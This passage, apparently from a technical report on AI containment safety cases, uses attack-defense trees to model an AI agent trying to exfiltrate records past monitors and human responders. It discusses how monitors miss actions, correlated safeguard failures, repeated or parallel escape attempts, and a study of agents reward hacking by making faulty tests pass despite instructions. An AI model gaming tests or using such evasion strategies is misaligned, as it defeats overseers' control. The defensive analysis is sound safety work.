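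The shape of the tree can't represent this. Kordy, Pouly and Schweitzer showed that an extra action never hurts the side that takes it, so better detection can only help as long as the other leaves keep their values. The developer therefore has to measure m and r together at each setting of the monitor and evaluate the tree once for each pair, because a range for r measured at one setting can't be assumed to hold at another.

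Automatic blocking makes containment less dependent on how fast reviewers work. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes a core approach to oversight in which monitors block an agent's actions before they cause harm. If every flagged action waits for a person's approval, a slow reviewer delays the agent's work but doesn't let any records out. However, 300 waiting actions a day would put the reviewers under pressure to approve them quickly. A wrong approval lets the records out just as a late response does, so r has to account for wrong approvals too.

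### Monitors that read internal activity

The value of m also depends on which model the developer is monitoring. Many monitors read a model's outputs and written reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's researchers expect such monitors to catch less over time because more of a model's thinking may happen outside its written reasoning. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than previous Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Taylor and colleagues, who track such properties in AISI's tests of new models, report that many are weakening, some faster than they expected. A developer therefore can't carry a value of 0.95 over from one model to the next without new tests.

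One alternative is to translate a model's internal activity into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool made of two language models. One turns the target model's activations, the numbers it computes as it works, into a written description. The other tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activations. It doesn't directly reward faithful or readable descriptions, though the descriptions became more informative as training went on. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool found cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this.

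By December 2026, Anthropic was basing some of its production monitors on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Lindsey reports that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. In the running example, such a monitor could be added beside the existing one under an OR. If it caught 60% of the actions that the existing monitor missed, m would rise from 0.95 to 0.98. The chance of the root event would fall only from 15.4% to 12.7%, because 10% of responses would still come too late. The new monitor's false alarms would also add to the reviewers' work.

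### Repeated attempts

The 15.4% chance applies to one attempt. If the agent makes ten independent attempts and keeps running after every failure, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.154)¹⁰, or 81%. If the developer ends the deployment the first time staff catch the agent, the chance stays at 15.4%. The agent tries both routes in each attempt, so an attempt can fail only if staff catch and stop the action on route 1.

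The tree is identical in both cases, because it ends with the attempt and the difference lies in what the developer does next. A small calculation on top of the tree can include this. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and c the chance that the developer lets the agent carry on after catching it. The agent makes its second attempt with probability c(1 − p), its third with probability c²(1 − p)², and so on. The chance of the root event over ten attempts is therefore:

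p × [1 + c(1 − p) + c²(1 − p)² + ... + c⁹(1 − p)⁹]

| Chance that the agent carries on after a catch (c) | Chance of the root event |
|---|---|
| 0 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 27% |
| 0.9 | 60% |
| 1 | 81% |

If c is 1, the developer would have to reduce the chance that a single attempt succeeds to about 0.5% to stay within a 5% limit for all ten. It would be much easier to decide in advance when a catch ends the deployment. But staff would then have to recognize that what they caught was an attempt. AISI includes ordinary mistakes among the things that monitoring needs to detect, and a reviewer may not be able to tell whether a harmful action was a mistake or an attempt. If the developer treats every catch as a mistake, fixes it and restarts the agent, c is close to 1.

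A safeguard that blocks an action without alerting anybody doesn't limit how often the agent can try either. Suppose the agent uses only route 2, and nobody looks at requests that the access limit refuses. One attempt has a 1% chance of success, well within the limit, but the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is almost 10%. The developer can prevent this by treating refused requests as flags.

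Ending the deployment also has to stop every copy of the agent. If ten copies make independent attempts simultaneously, the first catch comes too late to prevent the other nine, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 81% whatever the developer's policy. The analysis of what the response can stop therefore has to cover all the copies, not just the one that staff caught.

Assuming that attempts are independent is convenient, but it could overstate or understate the agent's chance of success. If the monitor always misses one kind of action and always catches the rest, repeating the same action ten times gains the agent nothing. If the agent can learn from its failures, later attempts may be more likely to succeed than the first. Repetition can also help the developer when the harm requires several successes. If the agent needed two independent successes and one catch ended the deployment,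 its chance of causing the harm would be 0.154², or 2.4%.

### Adding order and time

The simplest way to represent order in a tree is the ordered AND, also called a sequential AND. Arias and colleagues illustrate this with burglars who need 10 minutes to break into a museum and 5 to force open a display case. The burglars must get in before they can force the case, so the correct total is 15 minutes, which a sequential AND gives. An ordinary AND would give 10 minutes, because it allows two burglars to do both steps in parallel.

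The same mistake could affect the monitor and response. Suppose the agent sends 100 records a minute, so the thousandth leaves after 10 minutes. The monitor flags the transfer after 4 minutes, and staff take another 7 to stop it. An ordinary AND uses the longer of the two times, 7 minutes, so the developer appears to have 3 minutes to spare. A sequential AND adds the two times to get 11 minutes, which means staff stop the transfer a minute after the thousandth record has left.

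The developer needs a response within 6 minutes of the flag. If the agent sent records twice as fast and the monitor still took 4 minutes, staff would have only 1 minute. The value of r therefore depends on the agent's speed as well as the staff's. If staff respond to 90% of flags within 6 minutes but only 40% within 1 minute, the faster transfer raises the chance of the root event from 15% to 62%.

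A sequential AND can add up times but can't compare the total with a deadline, so Arias and colleagues allow conditions on nodes. In their main example, thieves bribe a museum guard and force a door, which sets off an alarm at the police station. They need 2 minutes to take the treasure, then either 3 minutes to leave by helicopter or 10 to leave by the emergency exit. The police arrive after 10 minutes. The thieves get away by helicopter, after 5 minutes, but not by the exit, which takes 12. The helicopter costs €500 and the exit is free, so an analyst who compared only costs would pick the exit, even though the police would catch the thieves.

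To analyze such trees, they turn every node into a small state machine that exchanges messages with its neighbors, and assign each node to an agent who carries it out. This lets them study how the number of attackers affects the result. One thief needs 3 hours to deal with the guard and the door, while two thieves can do both in 2 hours. With these times, the extra thief doesn't help in the race against the police, because the alarm goes off only after both steps. In a containment argument, the attackers could be copies of the model, and a reviewer who can handle only one flag at a time could represent an overloaded team.

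Software can also calculate which values let a defense succeed, such as the longest it can take to start. In the running example, the developer would get the 6-minute deadline, which is more useful to the people on call than a value for r.

### Checking strategies

Adding order and deadlines to a tree still gives each side a fixed plan. Aslanyan, Nielson and Parker (2016), in *Quantitative Verification and Synthesis of Attack-Defence Scenarios*, let each side choose its next action based on what has already happened. They use sequential operators to divide the tree into phases and describe each side's strategy as a decision tree. They then translate the attack-defense tree into a game in which some moves are the attacker's, some are the defender's and some are random. A program called a model checker examines every combination of strategies.

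In their example, an attacker wants to infect a computer. A virus sent by email arrives with probability 0.2, and one on a USB stick with probability 0.6. The anti-virus program stops the virus with probability 0.7. If it doesn't, the attacker has to run the file, which works with probability 0.75, and the defender can undo the damage with probability 0.85. Suppose the attacker uses only email and runs the file only if the virus gets through, while the defender acts only when there is something to stop. The attack then succeeds with probability 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.00675.

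The model checker finds that the best attacker uses both email and the USB stick, which raises the attacker's probability of success to 0.0229. A developer could use the same kind of check to test a containment claim, because it shows whether the defender can keep that probability below a given limit whatever the attacker does.

The game is not needed to get that one number, though, because bottom-up evaluation also gives 0.0229 if both sides take every available action. Both methods also give the same result, 0.41, for the larger case study, a warehouse with electronic tags on its goods. When actions are free and extra ones never hurt, each side's best strategy is to take them all, as bottom-up evaluation already assumes.

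Strategies matter once actions have costs. In the virus example, email, the USB stick and running the file cost 20, 80 and 50, or 150 in total. An attacker who runs the file only if the virus has got through pays that 50 only about 20% of the time, so the expected cost is about 110. The model checker can also answer combined questions, such as whether an attack on the warehouse can succeed at least 10% of the time for an expected cost of at most 150. (It can.)

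The method has limitations that matter for monitoring. It assumes that the basic actions succeed or fail independently. It also allows sequential operators only above the ordinary ones, so someone drawing the tree can't put m and r in order under "Stop the action". They would have to redraw the tree as a sequence of failures, in which the monitor misses the action, or catches it but the response is late. Most seriously, the method assumes that both sides know which earlier phases succeeded, but a developer whose monitor has missed an action doesn't know there is anything to respond to. Aslanyan and colleagues planned to extend the method to games in which the players see only part of what happens.

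All of these extensions make the safety case harder to produce, and most make it harder to check:

| Method | What it adds | Effort | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation for repeated attempts | What happens after a catch | A few lines of arithmetic and a value for c | A reviewer can check it by hand |
| Sequential AND | Order and total time | One more operator, with a rule for each attribute | Almost the same as an ordinary tree |
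| Multi-agent model (Arias and colleagues) | Deadlines, and who carries out each step | Times for the steps, a translation and a model checker | The tree is readable, but the state machines behind it are much less so |
| Game (Aslanyan and colleagues) | Choices that depend on earlier results | Probabilities, costs, a translation and a model checker | Software can turn the best strategy back into a decision tree, but the game itself is too large to read |

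The warehouse tree has 12 basic actions, but its game has 1,072 states and 2,052 transitions. The game has to include every combination of the actions in each phase, so ten actions in one phase produce 1,024 combinations. A reviewer who can't read the game has to trust the translation and the software.

For the running example, an ordinary tree with a separate calculation for repeated attempts is probably enough, as long as the developer measures r at realistic speeds and workloads. A game would be worth the extra work if the developer planned to change the safeguards during an attempt, for example by withdrawing most of the agent's permissions after one suspicious flag. The value of l would then depend on what had already happened on route 1.

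## Correcting for shared causes and repeated nodes

Kordy and Wideł calculate the cheapest way to steal money from a bank account. In their tree, the thief can either learn the PIN, steal the card and withdraw cash, or get the victim's user name and password and make a transfer online. The bank confirms transfers by text message, so the online route also requires stealing the victim's phone. Bottom-up evaluation gives a lowest cost of 165, for the cash route, but the correct figure is 140, for the online route.

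The error comes from phishing, in which the thief tricks the victim into typing login details into a fake website. One website gets both the user name and the password, but the tree has a phishing node under each:

| Step on the online route | Bottom-up cost | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing, for the password | 70 | 70 |
| Phishing, for the user name | 70 | 0 |
| Logging in and making the transfer | 10 | 10 |
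| Stealing the phone | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 210 | 140 |

A bank that trusted the bottom-up result would prepare for the wrong attack, a hidden camera at a cash machine.

The two phishing nodes are clones because they stand for the same act. Bossuat and Kordy correct the same kind of double counting in their tree for stealing an exam. The theft takes at least 165 minutes, but the total comes to 210 if the 45 minutes for getting into the teacher's laptop are counted twice.

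### Counting a shared step once

Repeated nodes don't distort some attributes, such as the lowest skill an attacker needs. But *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* points out that bottom-up evaluation also requires that unnecessary steps not affect the result. Suppose an attacker can succeed with step a alone or with a and b together, and the analyst wants the difficulty of the hardest attack. Step b is unnecessary, but if it is harder than a, bottom-up evaluation returns the difficulty of b.

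For costs, Kordy and Wideł run the bottom-up calculation twice. In the first run, they give phishing an infinite cost, so the result of 165 is the cost of the cheapest attack without it. In the second, they set the cost of phishing to zero, which lowers the cost of the online route to 70. They then add phishing's real cost, also 70, once, for a total of 140. The lower result, 140, is correct. Each further clone can double the number of runs, so ten clones may need 1,024 runs and thirty more than a billion.

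An analyst can also calculate from the list of pairs, since a set contains each action only once. A third option is a binary decision diagram, which branches on whether each basic action happens, one action at a time, and merges branches that leave the same decisions to make. In an example from *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, an attacker needs a or b, and also b or c. The costs are 3 for a, 2 for b and 4 for c. Bottom-up evaluation counts b twice and gives 4. A decision diagram might branch on b first. Doing b completes the attack at a cost of 2, while an attacker who doesn't do b needs both a and c, which cost 7, so the correct answer is 2. Fault-tree analysts use the same kind of diagram to calculate probabilities.

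| Method | Work required | When it is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up evaluation | Grows in line with the number of nodes | No clones, or an attribute that repeats don't affect |
| Repeated bottom-up runs | Up to doubles with each clone | Lowest cost, lowest skill and similar attributes |
| List of pairs | Can grow exponentially with the size of the tree | Any attribute that depends only on which actions are in each pair |
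| Decision diagram | Grows in line with the diagram, which can itself grow exponentially | Lowest cost and many other attributes, and probability |

No method is likely to be fast for every tree, because finding the smallest successful attack in a tree with shared nodes is NP-hard. But the analyst can separately evaluate any part that shares nothing with the rest of the tree, and a containment tree with only a few clones is easy to evaluate with any of these methods.

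### Errors in both directions

Counting a shared node twice in a probability calculation can make the risk look too high or too low. Suppose one reviewer guards two routes and is attentive 90% of the time. The reviewer stops everything on both routes when attentive and misses everything on both when not.

| What the agent needs | Treating the routes as independent | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
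| Success on either route | 1 − 0.90² = 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Success on both routes | 0.10² = 0.01 | 0.10 |

Treating the nodes as independent gives nearly twice the correct risk in the first case and a tenth of it in the second. If the reviewer's attention varied independently between the two routes, these figures would be correct and the two nodes would need different labels.

The same pattern holds for safeguards in general. Failures that coincide help the developer if any one failure lets the agent through, but hurt if the safeguards back each other up.

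In the original running example, no safeguard has a backup. Route 1 succeeds 14.5% of the time and route 2 succeeds 1%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is between 14.5% and 15.5%, however the two are correlated. Assuming independence therefore makes little difference in that example, but it becomes crucial once the developer adds a backup.

### A second monitor

Suppose the developer adds a second monitor on route 1 that flags 80% of harmful actions and alerts the same team. The action now goes unnoticed only if both monitors miss it. If they fail independently, this happens with probability 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, and the chance of the root event falls from 15.4% to 11.8%.

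But suppose that both monitors read the same log feed, and that in 4% of attempts the feed leaves out the harmful action. The individual miss rates are still 5% and 20%, so testing each monitor separately would give the same results as before. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, separates the common cause from the failures that remain. For two monitors, this gives:

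P(both miss) = q + (1 − q) × q₁ × q₂

Here q is the probability of the common cause, and q₁ and q₂ are the monitors' miss rates when it is absent. For the first monitor, q₁ = (0.05 − 0.04) / 0.96, or about 0.010. For the second, q₂ = (0.20 − 0.04) / 0.96, or about 0.167. The probability that both monitors miss is therefore 0.042, and the faulty feed accounts for 0.040 of this.

| Link between the monitors | Both miss | Chance of the root event |
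|---|---|---|
| None | 0.010 | 0.118 |
| Common cause in 4% of attempts | 0.042 | 0.146 |
| Second monitor misses everything the first one misses | 0.050 | 0.154 |

The faulty feed removes about four-fifths of the benefit of the second monitor. With the worst possible dependence, the second monitor adds nothing.

An author who knows about the feed still has to draw it correctly. The obvious way is to put "the feed is complete" under each monitor as something it requires. That makes the feed a clone, and bottom-up evaluation returns the original 11.8%. The feed should appear once, above both monitors:

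```
A monitor flags the action                  developer, AND
├── The feed is complete (s)                developer, 0.96
└── A monitor catches what the feed shows   developer, OR
    ├── First monitor (m1)                  developer, 0.990
    └── Second monitor (m2)                 developer, 0.833
```

Bottom-up evaluation now gives 14.6%. The list of pairs for the whole tree also reveals the weakness:

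({a1}, {s}), ({a1}, {m1, m2}), ({a1}, {r}), ({a2}, {l})

The second pair shows that each monitor has a backup, and the first shows that the feed has none.

*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* recommends protections that observe different things or use different technologies, signal paths or power sources. In the example, a cruder second monitor with its own source of data could be the better choice. If it caught only half of harmful actions but failed independently of the first, both monitors would miss the same harmful action 2.5% of the time, and the chance of the root event would be 13.1%.

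Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, similarly recommend that alignment research often prioritize techniques that fail in different conditions over more reliable ones that fail together. In their extreme example, ten protections each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together one time in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one time in ten if they always coincide.

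### When the link is unknown

Even if a developer knows nothing about how two failures are linked, their individual probabilities limit how often both can happen. If these are p and q, then:

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(p, q)

The chance that both monitors miss is between 0 and 0.05, so the root probability is between 10.9% and 15.4%. A safety case without evidence about how the monitors' misses are related should use 15.4%, which assumes that the second monitor adds no protection.

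The bounds do more damage to the case for the filter that the developer considered earlier. That filter stops 70% of transfers and appeared to reduce the chance of the root event to 4.6%, within the 5% limit. Without the independence assumption, the chance could be anywhere from 0 to 15.4%. The filter misses 30% of all transfers, and to keep the root within 5%, it can miss at most 32.6% of those that get past the other safeguards. The claim therefore fails if those transfers are even slightly harder for the filter to stop than average.

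### Partial links and Bayesian networks

A shared node represents a cause that affects every safeguard completely, but many dependencies are weaker. Kordy and Wideł acknowledge that clones capture only the strongest kind of dependence. In one of their examples, an attacker who knows the victim can guess a password faster but isn't guaranteed to succeed.

Two monitors can be linked in this way even if they share no equipment, because some actions are harder to recognize than others. Suppose the monitors fail independently within each kind of action:

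| Kind of action | Share of test cases | First monitor misses | Second monitor misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to recognize | 20% | 21% | 80% | 16.8% |
| Ordinary | 80% | 1% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All | 100% | 5% | 20% | 3.4% |

Both monitors miss the same action more than three times as often as their overall miss rates would imply if they were independent. The chance of the root event is 13.9% for this mix of actions, and would be 26% if the agent attempted only hard actions. That is above the 15.4% for the worst possible dependence because the bounds are calculated from fixed miss rates of 5% and 20%, and the agent's choice of action changes those rates.

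A Bayesian network can represent links like these. It is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables that depend on it. Each variable has a table of its probabilities given the variables that influence it. In the example above, a variable for how hard the action is would have arrows to both monitors.

Kordy, Pouly and Schweitzer, in *A Probabilistic Framework for Security Scenarios with Dependent Actions*, join such a network to an attack-defense tree. The tree determines which combinations of basic actions achieve the root event, and the network gives the probability of each combination. If x is a combination, f(x) is 1 when it achieves the root event and 0 when it doesn't. The probability of the root event is then:

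P(root) = Σ f(x) × p(x)

In their example, an attacker delivers a virus by email or on a USB stick. The user has an anti-virus program installed with probability 0.6. The program is running with probability 0.9 if it is installed and 0 otherwise. The attacker may also use a fake anti-virus program to disable the real one, and an attacker who does so is more likely to send the email.

Their tables give a probability of infection of about 29%. Treating the actions as independent, with the same overall rates, gives about 30%, but only because two large errors nearly cancel out. The independent calculation multiplies the chance that the program is installed, 0.6, by the overall chance that it is running, 0.54, and so puts the chance that it is installed and running at 32% instead of 54%. This makes infection look more likely. The calculation also ignores that somebody is more likely to run the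 virus once it has arrived, which makes infection look less likely. A reviewer who saw only the two totals would have no reason to suspect either error.

The sum has a term for every combination, so its length doubles with each added basic action. Kordy and colleagues shorten the calculation by handling one variable at a time, using only the parts of the formula that contain it. For the virus tree, this cuts the time from 3.422 seconds to 0.031. The method's performance on a large tree depends on how densely the variables are connected.

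For a safety case, estimating the probabilities is harder than calculating with them. A monitor that depends on four yes-or-no factors needs 16 probabilities, one for each combination, and most developers would struggle to justify even one. Kordy and colleagues chose theirs by intuition and left estimation to other research. A Bayesian network is therefore worth building only for links that the developer has measured. A shared node is enough for a cause that completely disables several safeguards.

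### Do AI safeguards fail together?

The best direct evidence comes from *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), which tested five safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before they run. One was a set of 174 fixed rules, and the other four were language models acting as judges. The test used 560 actions that the safeguards should have blocked.

| Pair of safeguards | Individual miss rates | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, observed |
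|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

When one of these two judges missed an action, the other also missed it about half the time. Choosing judges from different companies did not clearly help. If the second monitor in the running example also missed half of what the first one missed, the chance of the root event would be 13.1%.

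Yang also found that improving one safeguard doesn't necessarily improve a combination of safeguards. Additional rules reduced the rule set's own miss rate by a fifth, but stopped none of the actions that a combination of three judges had let through.

The result for rules and judges is encouraging, but it comes from a fixed set of actions that nobody had adapted to evade the safeguards. The rules missed 53% of a set of cloud-computing actions outside the area they were written for. A capable agent could choose actions to evade the safeguards, so a developer making a containment argument shouldn't assume that the observed 1.3% would hold.

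Related studies suggest that errors overlap well beyond this one test. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and a different kind of AI judge.

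In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) used AI coding agents to repeat a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote versions of a missile-defense program, and the versions often failed on the same inputs. The 48 agent-written programs that passed a preliminary test were each run on the same million random inputs. On 429 of these inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Monitors could similarly share a weakness if their designers all worked from the same incomplete description of harmful behavior.

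Redundancy still helped considerably. A single program failed on an average of 387 inputs, but a majority vote among three failed on 131. So a developer can reasonably claim some benefit from a backup, as long as they don't calculate it by multiplying the failure rates together.

### How one agent's behavior can spread

AI agents can also influence each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents from six models. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution would fail. It also received instructions not to bypass the tests and to report a task it couldn't complete as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

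When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, each labeled "accepted" or "rejected". In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. In further experiments, Vaid traced this increase to one line in the teams' instructions, which explained that passing the visible tests was enough for acceptance. Once the record contained a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

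Other experiments changed one feature of the record at a time, which makes them good evidence that the record caused the difference:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| An added line reports that an audit reversed the acceptance | Cheating falls from 96% to 68% |
| An AI reviewer checks the work and rejects all but 1 of 172 cheats | 34% of the agents who then see the cheat still cheat |
| An honest agent posts a warning, and the cheat has no label | 20% cheat |
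| An honest agent posts the same warning, but the record labels the cheat accepted | 82% cheat |
| The same agent moves to a new problem with an empty record | 70% cheat if they saw an accepted cheat earlier, 32% if they didn't |

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbors and one agent was told to cheat. Over later rounds, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30%. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents kept the share at 12%. The cheating didn't persist in the networks, though, and on a second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

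The effect also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. One OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, accounted for about 80% of the agents. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, so the percentages can't serve as leaf values for an agent that tries to take customer records.

A developer can't assume that agents with a shared record behave independently. Suppose a harmful action requires two agents to break a rule. If each independently broke it 7% of the time, both would do so about 0.5% of the time. But if the second agent saw that the system had accepted the first one's violation, and 94% of agents in that position also broke the rule, both would do so about 6.6% of the time.

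Influence between agents can also increase the number of attempts. The claim in the running example covers an attempt by one agent. If three others saw what it did and tried as well, the chance that at least one of four independent attempts succeeded would be 49%. Catching and rejecting the first attempt might not stop the others from trying if they could still read the record of it. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

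### Measuring dependence

To measure the link between two monitors, the developer has to run both on the same staged actions and count how many both miss. Separate tests can't reveal it, however large they are. For the two monitors in the running example, 1,000 staged actions would give roughly these results:

| Link between the monitors | Actions both miss | Correlation | Equivalent independent monitors |
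|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Common cause in 4% of attempts | 42 | 0.36 | 1.4 |
| Second monitor misses everything the first one misses | 50 | 0.46 | 1.3 |

The last column uses a measure from Yang, which is the number of independent monitors, each with the pair's average miss rate (a geometric mean), that would together miss as often as the pair does. The correlation can mislead because the highest possible value for monitors that miss 5% and 20% of actions is 0.46, which looks moderate. The number of joint misses is more useful because it can be used directly in the tree.

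The developer should also decide in advance what counts as a miss. One of Yang's judges often asked for human review instead of blocking an action, and five of the study's conclusions reversed depending on whether these requests counted as catches. In the running example, a request for review counts as a flag, so it belongs to m, and the human's response belongs to r.

Yang detected no link between the rules and the judges, but the data weren't sufficient to establish independence for any of the four pairs. A safety case doesn't need to establish independence if it uses an upper limit on the joint miss rate. If 10 of 1,000 staged actions got past both monitors, the developer could say with 95% confidence that at most about 1.7% of such actions would do so. With the other values unchanged, the chance of the root event would then be at most 12.4%.

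In deployment, nobody has a list of which actions were really harmful. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) approaches this problem by finding every set of error rates that is logically consistent with the judges' answers. Each set implies a value for how much more often the judges err together than they would if their errors were independent. The resulting range of values could help a developer notice a problem but wouldn't replace staged tests.

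Rare common causes are the hardest to measure. Even if two safeguards would meet RobotCorp's limit of 1 in 40,000 when independent, a common cause that disabled both once in 10,000 attempts would by itself exceed the limit fourfold. There is a 94% chance that this cause would not occur in 600 joint trials. For limits this low, the developer also has to examine how the safeguards work and list everything they share, including data feeds, underlying models, specifications, administrators and staff. Each shared item needs its own node in the tree or a reason for leaving it out.

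## Choosing defenses when the attacker can see them

Few developers can afford every safeguard they are considering, such as a better monitor, more people to respond to flags, or a filter. An attacker who knows which ones they chose will target whatever they left unprotected. An attack-defense tree can help them choose if it includes the costs of both attacks and defenses.

### Prices for both sides

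*Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes* (Copae, Soltani and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2025) assigns costs to both the defender's and the attacker's actions. The defender first picks a set of defenses. The attacker sees the set and responds with the lowest-cost attack that still succeeds.

In their example, the attacker has two routes, which cost 5 and 10. The defender can block the first for 4 and the second for 8, so there are four possible packages:

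| Defenses bought | Attacker's answer | Defender's cost, attacker's cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | The first route | (0, 5) |
| Against the first route | The second route | (4, 10) |
| Against the second route | The first route | (8, 5) |
| Both | No attack succeeds | (12, ∞) |

The pair (8, 5) drops out because the defender could get the same result for nothing. Paying 8 blocks a route that the attacker wasn't going to use. The other three pairs form the Pareto front, the set of pairs for which no other pair is at least as good on both measures and better on one.

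Which of the three options on the front the defender should buy depends on how much the attacker can spend. If the attacker can spend 7, a defense costing 4 is enough, but if the attacker can spend 10 or more, only the full package for 12 is enough. Kordy and Widel (2017), in *How well can I secure my system?*, had already used integer linear programming to choose defenses for one given budget, whereas a front covers every budget at once.

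A defense can add cost without making the cheapest attack more expensive. *Transformation of Attack-Defense Trees into 2-player Game Automata* (Fedorov, 2025) gives an example in which a data thief needs both a user's credentials and a decryption key, and the cheapest attack costs 40. Training people to recognize phishing costs 15 but leaves the cheapest attack at 40, because the thief has other ways to get the credentials. Keeping the key offline costs 30 and stops every attack. The Pareto front of defense cost and cheapest attack cost is therefore (0, 40) and (30, ∞), which excludes the training.

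### Computing the front

Listing every package works for two defenses, but twenty defenses give more than a million packages. For a tree without repeated nodes, Copae and colleagues work from the leaves upward, as in the earlier calculations, but compute a front at each node instead of a single number.

An attacker's action has one pair, such as (0, 5). A defender's action has two. If the defender doesn't buy it, the attacker gets past it for nothing, which gives (0, 0). If the defender buys it for 4, the attacker can't get past it, which gives (4, ∞). To combine two nodes, the algorithm matches every pair from one with every pair from the other. It adds the defender's costs, combines the attacker's costs with the usual operation for lowest cost, and discards any pair that is no longer on the front. For the two-route example:

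```
Route 1:  (0, 5) with (0, 0) and (4, ∞)    gives (0, 5), (4, ∞)
Route 2:  (0, 10) with (0, 0) and (8, ∞)   gives (0, 10), (8, ∞)

Root:     (0 + 0, min(5, 10))  =  (0, 5)
          (0 + 8, min(5, ∞))   =  (8, 5)      discarded
          (4 + 0, min(∞, 10))  =  (4, 10)
          (4 + 8, min(∞, ∞))   =  (12, ∞)
```

Shared nodes cause the same problem here as in the last section. Suppose a single filter, costing 6, blocks both routes, and the author draws it under each. The algorithm counts its cost twice and returns (0, 5), (6, 10) and (12, ∞). The middle pair describes a filter that is present on one route and absent on the other. The correct front is (0, 5) and (6, ∞). A developer relying on the algorithm's result would think full protection costs twice as much as it does.

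For such trees, Copae and colleagues use a binary decision diagram, which tests each basic action only once. It tests all the defender's actions before the attacker's, because the attacker chooses after seeing the defenses. The algorithm works from the ends of the diagram back to its start. An end has the value 0 if the attack succeeds there and ∞ if it fails. At each attacker action, the algorithm adds the action's cost to the branch where the attacker takes it, then keeps the lower of the two branches' values. At each defender action, it adds the action's cost to the branch where the defender takes it, combines the pairs from both branches and discards those that are not on the front.

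The size of the diagram depends heavily on the order of the questions, and finding the best order is NP-hard. Putting the defender's questions first also excludes some orders that might give a smaller diagram.

Even in a tree without shared nodes, the front can be too long to list. For example, an attack might have 20 required steps, each free for the attacker unless the defender blocks the free method and forces the attacker to use a paid one. If the 20 blocks cost 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and each paid method costs as much as the corresponding block, every package of blocks is on the front. This tree has only 81 nodes, but its front has 1,048,576 points.

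Such trees are probably rare in practice. Copae and colleagues tested random trees of up to 325 nodes and report that both methods can handle trees with several hundred nodes. Copae's master's thesis, also called *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes*, compares the two methods with other techniques, including integer linear programming. Working upward from the leaves was fastest for trees without shared nodes, and decision diagrams were most efficient for trees that had them. Either method should easily handle a containment tree small enough for a reviewer to read.

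### Earlier fronts

Before this, analysts could calculate Pareto fronts for attack-defense trees for only one side at a time. *Pareto Efficient Solutions of Attack-Defence Trees* (Aslanyan and Nielson, 2015) weighs a player's probability of success against that player's costs. Every action has two probabilities of success, one if the player pays for it and a lower one if not. For example, a security camera might fail by itself but is more likely to fail if somebody pays to disable it.

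In the paper's example, an attacker wants to remove the electronic tags from goods in a warehouse. The Pareto front runs from no chance of success at no cost to a 97% chance at a cost of 695, the cost of taking every action available to the attacker. The defender's actions are treated as free, so the front doesn't show which defenses the warehouse's owner should buy. As with the other bottom-up methods, the result is reliable only if no action appears twice in the tree.

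Aslanyan and Nielson describe their algorithm as linear in the size of the tree, but they count each operation on sets of pairs as one step, however large the sets are. A long Pareto front would still make each operation slow.

Fila and Wideł, in *Efficient attack–defense tree analysis using Pareto attribute domains*, allow more measures and also handle repeated actions. Their case study is a customer who reconfigures an electricity meter to lower the bill. The tree has 68 nodes, and the measures are money, time and three kinds of skill (cybersecurity, technical and social). With no countermeasures in place, the front has four points:

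| Money | Cybersecurity skill | Technical skill | Social skill | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €14 | Basic | Advanced | None | Under a week |
| €0 | None | Basic | Expert | Under a week |
| €0 | None | None | Expert | Under six months |
| €0 | None | Advanced | Basic | Under six months |

An analyst who compared only the monetary costs of the attacks would have overlooked the first one, because the others are free. The first attack is the only one that doesn't require dealing with other people.

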